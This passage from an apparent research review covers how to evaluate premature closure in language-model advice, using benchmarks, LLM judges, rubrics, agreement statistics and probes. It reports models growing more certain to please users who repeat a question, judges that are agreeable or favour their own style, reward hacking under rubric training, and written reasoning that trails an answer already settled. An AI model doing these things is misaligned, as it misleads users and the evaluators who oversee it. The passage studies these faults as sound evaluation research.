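The score measures how far an answer leans towards or against the narrator, not closure. "Sarah was definitely tired" scores 0 because tiredness implies nothing about the narrator, even though the answer presents one explanation as certain. An answer saying that Sarah was definitely impressed and definitely envious also scores 0. An evaluator who wants to measure closure should use the certainty labels directly.

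#### What disclosing symptoms changed

In the first answers, 30% of explanations were negative when the narrator disclosed nothing, 39% when the narrator disclosed depression and 34% when the narrator disclosed social anxiety. The share that reflected well on the narrator also rose, from 18% to about 21% after either disclosure. Both shares can rise together because the rubric counts anyone's distress as negative. For example, "She felt overwhelmed" counts as a negative explanation even though it doesn't criticize the narrator.

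Fong and colleagues suggest that the models were protecting the narrator's self-image. Disclosure did not make the first answers more certain, and slightly fewer explanations had high certainty.

Emotional support also became much more common during the conversations, rising from almost none of the first answers to 66% of the last ones when there was no disclosure. But the rubric counts support only when a model acknowledges feelings the user has expressed, and first messages without a disclosure usually expressed none. Some of the rise reflects feelings that came up only in the follow-up messages.

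### Why the first answers look so tentative

In MentalLoom's first answers, 94% of the explanations were only "possible" when the narrator disclosed nothing. Yuan and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten answers showed closure. The models differed, but much of the gap between the two results comes from what the researchers asked and counted.

MentalLoom's first request is for a list of plausible explanations, so a model that follows the instruction will name several. The rubric scores even a flat statement as "possible" if it appears in that list. A high share of tentative explanations is therefore almost guaranteed, and it shows only that the models could produce alternatives when told to. Yuan and colleagues' prompts were more like the employee's message, which leaves it up to the model whether to offer alternatives.

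MentalLoom's second request is a fairer comparison because it asks what the model thinks. The table gives the results without a disclosure, averaged over the eight models.

| Request | Possible | Likely | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: list plausible explanations | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Second: what do you think explains it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| Third: the same, still unsettled | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
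| Fourth: the same, needs a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

When the request changed from a list to an opinion, the average share of explanations that models favoured or stated with high certainty rose from 6% to 46%. Models differed widely on the opinion request, with a share of 91% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17% for Mistral-Small-24B.

These percentages are shares of explanations, while Yuan and colleagues counted whole answers. If every answer named two explanations and favoured one, only 50% of explanations would be favoured, but every answer would lean towards a single reading. The 46% could therefore mean that nearly every answer leaned towards one reading, or that about half committed completely and the rest not at all.

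MentalLoom also leaves out advice given separately from an explanation. Yuan and colleagues treated such advice as a main way that closure occurs. An answer could describe every explanation as "possible", advise the narrator to confront Sarah, and still look tentative.

The prompts therefore explain most of the difference in how certain the first answers sound, but not all of the difference in closure rates, because the two studies define closure differently. An evaluator could separate these causes by giving the same models both kinds of request in new conversations and coding every answer under both definitions.

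### Asking again without new evidence

Fong and colleagues report that certainty was higher by the end of the conversation, although the user had added no new facts about the event. If repeated asking makes a model more certain, anxious users who keep returning to the same incident would get the least justified answers.

The table supports this only in part. The largest rise came between the first and second requests, when the question changed. After that, only the user's account of their feelings changed. Average certainty on the three-point scale fell from 1.48 after the second request to 1.28 after the third, then rose to 1.44 after the fourth. The pattern was similar after both kinds of disclosure. In all three conditions, models favoured or were certain of a smaller share of explanations at the end than after the second request.

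High certainty rose from 1.9% of explanations without a disclosure at the second request to 4.9% at the fourth. Nearly all of the increase came from two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (6.5% to 18.3%) and Nemotron-3-Super (3.2% to 14.4%). None of the other six changed by more than about two percentage points.

Fong and colleagues obtained better evidence by also sending the final request without the earlier conversation. The models expressed greater certainty when the request came at the end of the conversation. The user's plea for a clear answer can't explain the difference, since it appeared in both versions. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted the repeated questions as dissatisfaction with uncertainty and responded with answers more likely to please the user. Alternatively, a model may tend to keep a reading it favoured in an earlier answer.

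Other studies suggest that the effect of empty turns depends on how researchers measure confidence. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models guess a city from a series of clues, and sometimes replaced a clue with an exchange that contained no information. After such an exchange, the probability the models assigned to their answer being true rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. When the researchers instead asked whether the clues were sufficient to establish the answer, confidence usually fell, in one case from 14% to 3%. In a different guessing game, the probability assigned to the answer being true also tended to fall.

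Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models factual questions and then simply asked them to answer again. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, but the probability it assigned to the words in its answer often rose. These questions had correct answers, unlike MentalLoom's, so the results may not carry over to questions about motives. They do show that when one measure of confidence rises during a conversation, it is only weak evidence that the model has become more certain overall.

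The clearest test of closure would be to ask a model the employee's question in a new conversation and again, in the same words, after two earlier rounds of questioning. The evaluator would compare the share of answers that commit to one reading and check whether the advice had changed. If the model moves from suggesting a neutral question to suggesting an apology, repeated questioning has produced closure, whether or not the answer still includes the word "probably".

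### Coding the three answers to the employee

The closed answer told the employee it sounded as though her recent work had disappointed her supervisor, and that she should apologise. The open answer listed tiredness, hidden pressure and something she did as possible causes, gave 60 to 40 odds that the cause had nothing to do with her, and suggested a neutral question. The evasive answer said that there may be many reasons and that only she could decide what it meant. The table applies the four questions and both published schemes to all three answers.

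| Answer | Four questions | Yuan and colleagues' codes | MentalLoom's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | One reading, favoured; advice depends on it | Closure by alignment and unwarranted advice | One "likely" explanation; score −67% |
| Open | Both readings, slight lean; advice suits either | Uncertainty preserved, unless a lean or a single next step counts as closure | Three "possible" and one "likely"; score +8% |
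| Evasive | No specific reading, no advice | No closure pattern | No explanation to score |

A coder can easily identify the closed answer with Yuan and colleagues' codes, and might add a third code, for false hedging, because of "it sounds as though". The open answer is harder to classify. Its neutral question counts against it as a "next action" under the broad rule but not under the narrow one. A coder might also object to its 60/40 lean, because Yuan and colleagues want models to avoid ranking explanations prematurely. The evasive answer shows none of their closure patterns, so a coder who looks only for those would rate it at least as highly as the open one. Yuan and colleagues also recommend presenting several interpretations. Making this a requirement would separate the two answers, because the evasive one doesn't do it.

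In MentalLoom's scheme, the closed answer contains one explanation that reflects badly on the employee. The phrase "It sounds as though" counts as "likely", so the score is −1 × 2/3, or −67%. The open answer has four explanations. Tiredness and hidden pressure contribute 0, the possibility that she did something wrong contributes −1/3, and the explanation it favours, a cause unrelated to her, contributes 2/3. The average is 1/12, or about +8%.

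The highest certainty label in both answers is "likely", so an evaluator who recorded only the strongest claim in each would see no difference between them. The hedged apology from earlier would look more tentative than either, because its only explanation is introduced with "perhaps" and so would be labelled "possible". MentalLoom's scale records well how strongly an answer favours a reading, but an evaluator also needs to record whether the answer would lead the employee to apologise for something she may not have done.

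## Checking the graders when no answer is correct

Careful coders could disagree about whether the 60/40 lean in the open answer to the employee counts as a verdict, and a single coder might find both views defensible under the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and traces it to missing context and vague definitions of what the raters are judging.

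Evaluators usually check an LLM judge by counting how often it agrees with a gold label for each answer. This is a problem for evaluators who avoided gold labels for the questions, because they then need gold labels for the answers.

### Letting raters mark every defensible label

Most such checks use forced choice, where each rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets instead, which include every label a rater considers reasonable. In a closure test with the labels "closed" and "open", a rater could mark either label or both.

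They compare four ways of combining the ratings. With forced choices, the evaluator can keep the most common label or the proportion of raters who chose each label. With response sets, the evaluator can record the proportion of raters who accept each label, or list every label accepted by enough raters, such as half of them.

Suppose ten people rate the 60/40 answer, and two LLM judges each rate it ten times. All the counts are invented.

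| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "closed" | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Accept only "open" | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Accept both | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Forced choice, closed/open | 4/6 | 4/6 | 8/2 |
| Most common forced choice | open | open | closed |
| Share accepting "closed" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Share accepting "open" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Five people accept both labels. When they have to pick one, four of them give the answer the benefit of the doubt and choose "open". Judge B accepts both labels half the time but always picks "closed" when it has to choose.

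Judge A looks perfect and Judge B looks poor on forced choices. On response sets, however, Judge B matches people exactly, while Judge A has a squared error of (0.8 − 0.4)² + (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.17. If the evaluator wants to flag every answer that at least half of people would accept as closed, Judge B correctly flags this answer and Judge A misses it.

Judge A and the people both split 4 to 6, so no statistic based only on forced choices could tell them apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible combination of acceptable labels has its own option.

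### How much the choice of method matters

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges, describes one reversal in detail. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

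The human response sets in these experiments were estimates, because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed that some share of the people who gave the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of shares. They based the range on the LLM judges, which they could prompt for both a forced choice and a response set. For the fluency of summaries, the share ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

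The 31% is therefore the worst result under a set of assumptions, and typical losses were smaller. When the assumed share was below about 0.2 to 0.3, one way of comparing the forced-choice proportions selected judges that were almost as good. None of the tasks involved premature closure, so nobody knows how large the share would be for it. It could be high, since answers that give advice often lean toward one option while hedging.

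A closure test can avoid most of this uncertainty with little effort. When there are two labels, adding the option "either label is defensible" fully specifies the task. For evaluators who already have forced-choice labels, Guerdan and colleagues suggest having people rate a small sample both ways. In their experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

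The extra option also lets the evaluator report the closure rate as a range. If raters call 60 of 100 answers closed, 25 open and 15 either, the rate is 60% to 75%, depending on how strictly one defines closure. As with "cannot tell", some raters will choose "either" to save effort, so the sample should include a few clearly closed answers, such as one that tells the employee her work was poor and she must apologise.

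### Agreeing on what a good answer contains

Another approach is to have experts agree on what a good answer must contain without agreeing on its conclusion. *MoReBench*, by Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), does this for moral reasoning, with 1,000 dilemmas and rubrics written by 53 people who had a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy.

For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 yes-or-no criteria and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Each criterion had to test a single point and apply to most good answers, not just one line of argument. Experts were also told to consider whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about other people's motives, a common form of premature closure in interpersonal advice. A second expert edited the rubric, and the research team reviewed it.

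Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one side, and other experts did so for the opposite side. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. There is no sign of a large bias, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out one of several points. Because even good reasoning by experts scored well below 1, a model with a middling score has not necessarily reasoned badly.

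Narrow criteria also help graders agree. Two experts who judged whether answers met each criterion reached a kappa of 0.75. LLM judges were less reliable. The best, GPT-5, scored 77 out of 100 on a measure that combines the two kinds of grading error. Chiu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which scored 76 and is much cheaper.

### How a rubric can reward an unsupported verdict

Chiu and colleagues publish the full rubric for one dilemma, in which an expedition leader has minutes to decide whether to climb on for the sake of medical research or turn back. Alex, the strongest climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The table applies the rubric to two imaginary answers, and an answer earns the points for a fault by avoiding it. Both answers mention every consideration in the rubric, but one ends with "So push on" and the other gives no verdict.

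| Criteria | Points | List, then "So push on" | List, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 criteria on the dilemma and its considerations | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Does not call one option universally correct or suggest leaving Alex behind | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| States a clear conclusion | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains how the reasoning justifies the conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirms that the conclusion fits the values discussed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
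| Total | 51 | 46 | 43 |

The unsupported verdict scores 90%, while a well-argued answer that leaves out grant funding and two points about professional reputation would get 45.

Demanding a decision is reasonable here because the team can't wait. But for the woman with a job offer abroad and a father in poor health at home, an answer that explains what her choice depends on would lose marks under the same criterion. Chiu and colleagues allow experts to accept an explanation of the trade-offs instead of a verdict, especially when the model is advising a person. Whether an open answer loses marks therefore depends on who wrote the rubric. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 met only 32% and 39% of the criteria for helpful outcomes, which Chiu and colleagues attribute to the models' tendency to recommend a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. These scores are for the models' reasoning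 before the final answer, so the advice users received may have been more definite.

In *Position* (2026), a review of moral evaluations, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues argue that rubrics can reward a model for listing considerations without integrating them, or penalise it for leaving reasoning implicit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the effects of training a model on rubric scores. About 90% of the weight in its rubrics rewarded the presence of some content, and under 10% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. When judges rated the answers without a rubric, the trained model won on completeness but lost on every other measure, including overall quality.

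An evaluator could write a rubric for answers to the employee's message that gives two points each for naming a work-related cause, naming an unrelated cause, noting that the supervisor has made no complaint, suggesting a way to find out more, and recommending a clear next step. An answer that does all this and then tells her to apologise gets 10 out of 10. Deducting 3 points for advice that suits only one reading still leaves 7. Reporting separately whether the advice suits only one reading is safer, because points for coverage then can't make up for that failure.

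#### When the criteria are too specific

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many MoReBench criteria break the benchmark's own rule that they should suit most good answers. They had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 public criteria and propose changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

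Zhu and Lazar conclude that the low scores were largely due to the wording. That is plausible, but the new rubrics also barely separate the models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A criterion that nearly every answer meets is fair to all lines of argument but provides little information about any of them. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that the rubric method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the model's weighing of the considerations, which matters most in a closure test.

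They also found that models can suggest criteria that experts' rubrics lack. For 100 of the dilemmas, they had 11 models write rubrics and compared each one with the experts' version. The models' rubrics had 816 criteria about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion that the experts' versions lacked, while the experts' versions had 102 that the models' lacked. For separating facts from assumptions, the counts were 371 and 55. Both topics are central to premature closure, so an evaluator could improve a rubric by having a model suggest criteria and letting experts decide which to keep.

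### Faults of LLM judges

An LLM judge may give the same answer a different score each time. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 open-weight models to score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report similar inconsistency across several text-generation tasks.

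The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. In 50% of pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score on a five-point scale, and in another 43% it tied the two. A judge asked to rate from 1 to 5 how open an answer is might give nearly everything a 4. Girrbach and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 30% and 4 a probability of 70%, the result is 3.7. Running the judge ten times and averaging the scores has a similar effect, but neither method corrects a judge that consistently favours one kind of answer.

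Judges do have consistent preferences. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and explicit uncertainty. It then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute. The weights differed considerably between judges, but each judge's weights were stable when the researchers split the data. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

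Cao and colleagues do not show which judges prefer confident prose and which prefer neutral prose, but either preference would distort a closure test. A judge that prefers confident prose may rate the closed answer to the employee higher overall than the open one, while one that prefers neutral prose may rate the evasive answer highest. A judge may also be prone to closure itself, as models were in Xu's fact-checking study when they took a side on conflicting claims.

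A judge's preferences matter less if the evaluator asks narrow questions. When two judges in Cao and colleagues' study chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that were strongly affected by response order, and comparisons where a judge's choice changed when the order was reversed. An evaluator can therefore ask which readings an answer names and whether its advice suits only one of them, then combine the replies with a fixed rule. This works better than stating priorities in a prompt, because Cao and colleagues found that rubric prompts did not directly control how judges weighted the attributes. But narrow questions can also be hard. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

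Models can also favour text that resembles their own writing. A judge that often writes "it sounds as though" before committing to one explanation might accept the same phrase from another model as sufficient caution. To guard against this, Chiu and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy separately for answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and for two kinds of dilemma, then used the lowest result.

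Favouritism is difficult to detect from scores alone. In Zhu and Lazar's study, gpt-oss-120b gave its own answers an average of 70.2, close to the 70.9 it gave those of 13 other models. The 70.2 could still be generous if people would have given its answers 60. Checking this requires having people grade the same answers.

### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

In the invented results below, two pairs of graders each label 100 answers and agree on 90, but kappa is much lower for the first pair.

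| | Mostly closed answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "closed" | 88 | 45 |
| Both say "open" | 2 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

In the first column, each grader calls 93 answers closed, because five of the ten disagreements go each way. They would agree on about 87% of answers by chance, and their actual agreement is only three percentage points higher. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox.

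The low kappa points to a real problem, although some researchers dismiss kappa as too harsh when one category is rare. When one of these graders labels an answer "open", the other agrees only 4 times in 14 (29%), compared with 95% for "closed". The low agreement on "open" is a concern for anyone measuring how often models leave questions open.

The low kappa is also imprecise, because it depends on very few answers. If the graders had agreed that three of the ten disputed answers were open, raw agreement would rise only to 93%, but kappa would rise to about 0.55. The evaluator can make kappa more precise by checking more open answers, for example by adding some written by people for this check. Kappa for the enlarged sample would not apply to the original mix of closed and open answers, so the evaluator should report results for the two types separately.

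Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real judges. In *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, they had 14 models judge whether comments on students' code were valid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so overall accuracy still looked high.

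A judge exactly at those limits would be right about 91% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.24, while a judge that accepted every comment unread would be right 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Adding more judges helped only a little, because they shared the same bias and voting could not remove it. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19% of the invalid comments, and rejecting any comment that at least four of them called invalid caught 31%.

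### A minimum check

Before using an LLM judge to label thousands of answers, an evaluator should have two people independently label a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Both should have the "either label is defensible" option. The evaluator can then compare the judge's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other. If the two people reach a kappa of only 0.5, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them is doing about as well as a third person would.

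A judge should come from a different model family than the models it grades, so a test that covers every major developer needs at least two judges. The judges should also grade some of the same answers, because otherwise a difference between two models' closure rates might only reflect a difference between the judges.

The evaluator should report agreement separately for whether an answer gives a verdict and for which side the verdict takes. Suppose people find a verdict in 70 of 100 answers to the employee and none in the other 30. The judge picks the same side as people in 68 of the 70 and labels the other two non-verdicts, but it also finds a verdict in 15 of the 30. Overall agreement is 83%, and the judge never gets the side wrong. But it labels only half of the non-verdicts correctly, and it reports a closure rate of 83% when people would report 70%.

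If the errors are this regular, the evaluator can correct for them. Jain and colleagues use a formula for this. Applied to closure, it gives the judge's reported rate as *R* = *ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *b*), where *g* is the true closure rate, *a* is the share of verdicts the judge labels correctly, and *b* is the share of non-verdicts it labels correctly. In this example, *a* is 68/70, or 0.97, and *b* is 0.50. If the judge reports a closure rate of 90% for a new model, solving for *g* gives about 85%.

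The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every model, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. This assumption could fail for a model that hedges unusually, so people should label some answers from every model tested.

The correction also needs enough non-verdicts. With 15 of 30 recognised, the 95% range for *b* is 33% to 67%, so the new model's true closure rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 89%, before counting other sources of error. With 50 of 100 recognised, the range for the closure rate narrows to about 81% to 87%. One hundred non-verdicts is therefore a sensible minimum for comparing models whose closure rates may differ by 10 points.

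## Finding out whether the model noticed the ambiguity

Good graders can establish that an answer is closed, but not why. Suppose a model tells the employee that her recent work has disappointed her supervisor. It could give the same reply for any of three reasons. The model may have had no other explanation to offer. It may have been able to offer one but left it out. Or it may have settled on her work as the explanation before writing anything, then added a few sentences weighing alternatives that could not have changed its conclusion.

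The remedy depends on why the model gave only one reading. A model that has no other reading to offer needs more information, perhaps from a search or from the user, and an instruction to keep an open mind won't provide it. A model that can name other readings but leaves them out needs a different prompt or different rewards in training. If a model settles too early, more thinking time may only produce a longer justification, so it is better to ask for other readings in a separate step before asking for an answer.

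### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

Su and Cardie also compared models' judgements of questions with their responses to them. The ten models that judged AmbigQA questions, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, answered the same 1,000 questions in a separate task. GPT-5-nano recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models.

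| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

GPT-4.1 called most of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but almost never asked what the user meant. Most of these models call questions ambiguous too often, so a fairer measure of whether a model recognised ambiguity is how much more often it applied the label to ambiguous questions than to clear ones. For GPT-4.1 the difference is 24 percentage points, still far above the 0.3% rate at which it asked for clarification. For Qwen2.5-14B it is under two points, so there is little sign that it recognised ambiguity. AmbigQA's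 annotators missed some readings of questions they marked as clear, which may make these differences slightly too small.

The clarifying questions need the same comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least asked more often on ambiguous questions (2.3%) than on clear ones (0.2%).

The answering task probably makes the models look more prone to premature closure than they were. Su and Cardie asked for a direct answer, and a reply that gave both dates for the first Harry Potter film would count as an answer, not as a clarifying question. The grader's labels also conflict. The grader found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, no refusals and almost no clarifying questions, but it classed only 91.7% as containing only an answer. Even if all the remaining responses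 had asked for clarification, the clarification rate would be about 8%, still well below 24%.

The judging task has the opposite weakness, because its prompt included a definition of ambiguity and an instruction to list any interpretations the model found. A model may find a second reading when asked to look for one, even if that reading played no part in its answer. Xu's check on conflicting claims has the same weakness.

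An evaluator can still use the gap to choose a remedy by adding a third prompt that tells the model to answer if the question is clear and to ask for clarification if it is not. If the model then asks about the ambiguous questions and answers the clear versions, a better prompt is enough. If it asks about both, or neither, the prompt has not helped it tell them apart.

Su and Cardie also ran both tasks with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages improved most models' answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o called only 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80%. A passage that answers one reading can apparently lead a model to treat the question as settled, so anyone testing a chatbot that searches the web should leave the search on.

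Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever people rate as helpful, but they did not test this.

### Looking for ambiguity inside the model

With open-weight models, researchers can examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, instead of asking the model whether a question is ambiguous. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict something about the input from those numbers. *FinInteract* (2026) reports that the activations of four Qwen models could be used to tell ambiguous financial questions from clarified versions. The activations also carried information about the kind of ambiguity, but the models did not act on it.

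The comparison was between a question alone and the same question followed by extra context, so some of the difference could come from the added text rather than from removing the ambiguity. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that ambiguous and clear sentences formed clusters in models' activations, but found no direction that uniquely coded for ambiguity.

Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used closely matched pairs of questions, such as "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" with and without "2006". When they added the average difference in activations between such pairs to Qwen3-4B's activations, the model declined to answer both ambiguous and clear questions more often. The difference affects what the model does, but it may partly represent a general tendency to decline.

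### Readings for which the model has no answer

A model can also miss an ambiguity because it knows only one of the answers. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that ambiguity therefore depends on both the model and the question. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

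Let *P* be the ideal distribution of answers to a question *x*, and *Q* the distribution of the model's answers. Tang and colleagues define two sets:

- *W*(*x*) = {*y* : *P*(*y* | *x*) > 0}, all the valid answers.
- *M*(*x*) = {*y* in *W*(*x*) : *Q*(*y* | *x*) > 0}, the valid answers that this model can produce.

In practice, "> 0" means "not negligible", because a language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text. The question is ambiguous in the world if *W* has more than one member, and ambiguous for the model if *M* does. In the example, *W* has two members, while the size of *M* depends on which films the model knows. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model that knows both films (two members in *M*) should ask which one the user means, a model that knows only the 2016 film (one member) should answer, and a model that knows neither (no members) should abstain.

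They estimate *M* by checking whether a model can infer a reading of the question from an answer, then recover the answer from that reading. The model lists plausible answers several times. For each answer, it writes a version of the question to which that answer would be correct, such as one that specifies the 1967 film. It then answers each new question repeatedly. The original answer stays on the list only if the model gives it often enough and more often than any other.

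Tang and colleagues tested this method on two sizes of Qwen3, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. It recovered the models' answer sets best in seven of twelve comparisons with other methods, but on AmbigQA it recovered GPT-5.5's set exactly for only 20% of questions. Errors in the dataset's lists of answers explain some of the misses. Stronger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all.

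The rule for a model with one available answer is too permissive for a closure test. A user who means the 1967 film and is told "Scarlett Johansson" has received a premature verdict, whatever the model knew. The model may know there are two films but know only one cast, in which case it should say which film its answer refers to. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that *M* leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. The test should therefore use *W* to decide whether an answer closed prematurely, and *M* can help explain why.

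Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the model's answer to the employee's question. When asked, the models that Fong and colleagues tested listed several explanations for a friend's coldness, and suggesting that a supervisor is tired takes no special knowledge. Missing knowledge is a more likely explanation when a reading depends on a custom, such as what silence means in a particular workplace culture.

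### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

Many models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. The model may appear to be weighing alternatives when its answer is already fixed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test for this by cutting the reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they ask the model for its final answer several times and record how often it matches the answer given after the full reasoning.

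If the share starts low and climbs, the reasoning probably contributed to the answer. If it is high from the start, the model had probably already settled, which Gai and colleagues call premature confidence. They classify each case by the rank correlation between the share and the position of the cut, and count anything below 0.4 as premature. Rank correlation ignores how high the share is, so a share that rises steadily from 90% to 100% has a correlation of 1 and counts as gradual, even though the model had nearly decided at the start. As a check, they used a second measure that includes the share's height, and it gave the same classification in more than 87% of cases.

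They applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and used o3-mini to count flaws in the reasoning. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident reasoning had an average of 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for gradual reasoning. The relative differences were much smaller on graduate-level science (2.78 and 2.50), law-school admission questions (5.84 and 4.36) and long reasoning puzzles (1.14 and 1.05).

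One example from Gai and colleagues casts some doubt on their flaw counts. The question asked which idea a man called James might *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favour one option and then chose another. They describe this as contradicting its reasoning, but rejecting an option because James would like it is consistent with the question. If o3-mini often mistook consistent reasoning for a contradiction, some of the counted flaws are not real.

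*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to measure when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settle on an answer. The first was to interrupt the reasoning and force an answer, as Gai and colleagues did. The second was to train a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far. The third was to have Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and report whether it had indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the text is lagging behind the decision.

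On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, well before the reader could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all three methods started near chance, and their accuracy rose at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The contrast between the two sets was smaller for GPT-OSS. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so they usually accompanied a real change.

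Early commitment is harmless on a recall question if the model knows the answer, but it is a fault when the evidence doesn't justify any answer. Neither study included questions of the latter kind. Boppana and colleagues found less early commitment on harder questions, while Gai and colleagues found that training by trial and error on hard problems can produce more of it. We therefore can't predict from difficulty alone how a model will handle the employee's message.

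Gai and colleagues also trained models to build confidence gradually, by penalising high early confidence. This raised accuracy on hard arithmetic puzzles by 42 percentage points compared with ordinary training. But in these experiments they measured confidence as agreement with the correct answer, which an ambiguous question does not have. Someone would have to adapt the method before using it to reduce premature closure.

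### Timing commitment to the token

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the moment of commitment more exactly. At each token (a word or piece of a word) before the answer appears, the researchers calculate the probability that the model would continue with "yes" and the probability that it would continue with "no", in the wording the task requires. They then take the difference between the logs of the two probabilities, δ = log *Q*(yes) − log *Q*(no). A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability the two answers share.

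The model commits at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ never switches sides. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the first token at which a program can read the answer. Suppose δ is 0.4, 2.5, −0.6, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.4 at six successive tokens, and "yes" appears at the seventh. The 2.5 does not count because δ then switches sides, so the model commits at the fourth token and the lead is three.

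Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct decide whether the sum of four numbers was even and write a short, fixed explanation before its verdict. The verdict appeared after about 43 tokens on average, and the model had committed to its answer 17 tokens earlier. When it had to say which of two sums was larger, the verdict appeared after about 37 tokens, and the model had committed 31 tokens earlier. The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct, and in eight cases the model had committed to a wrong answer.

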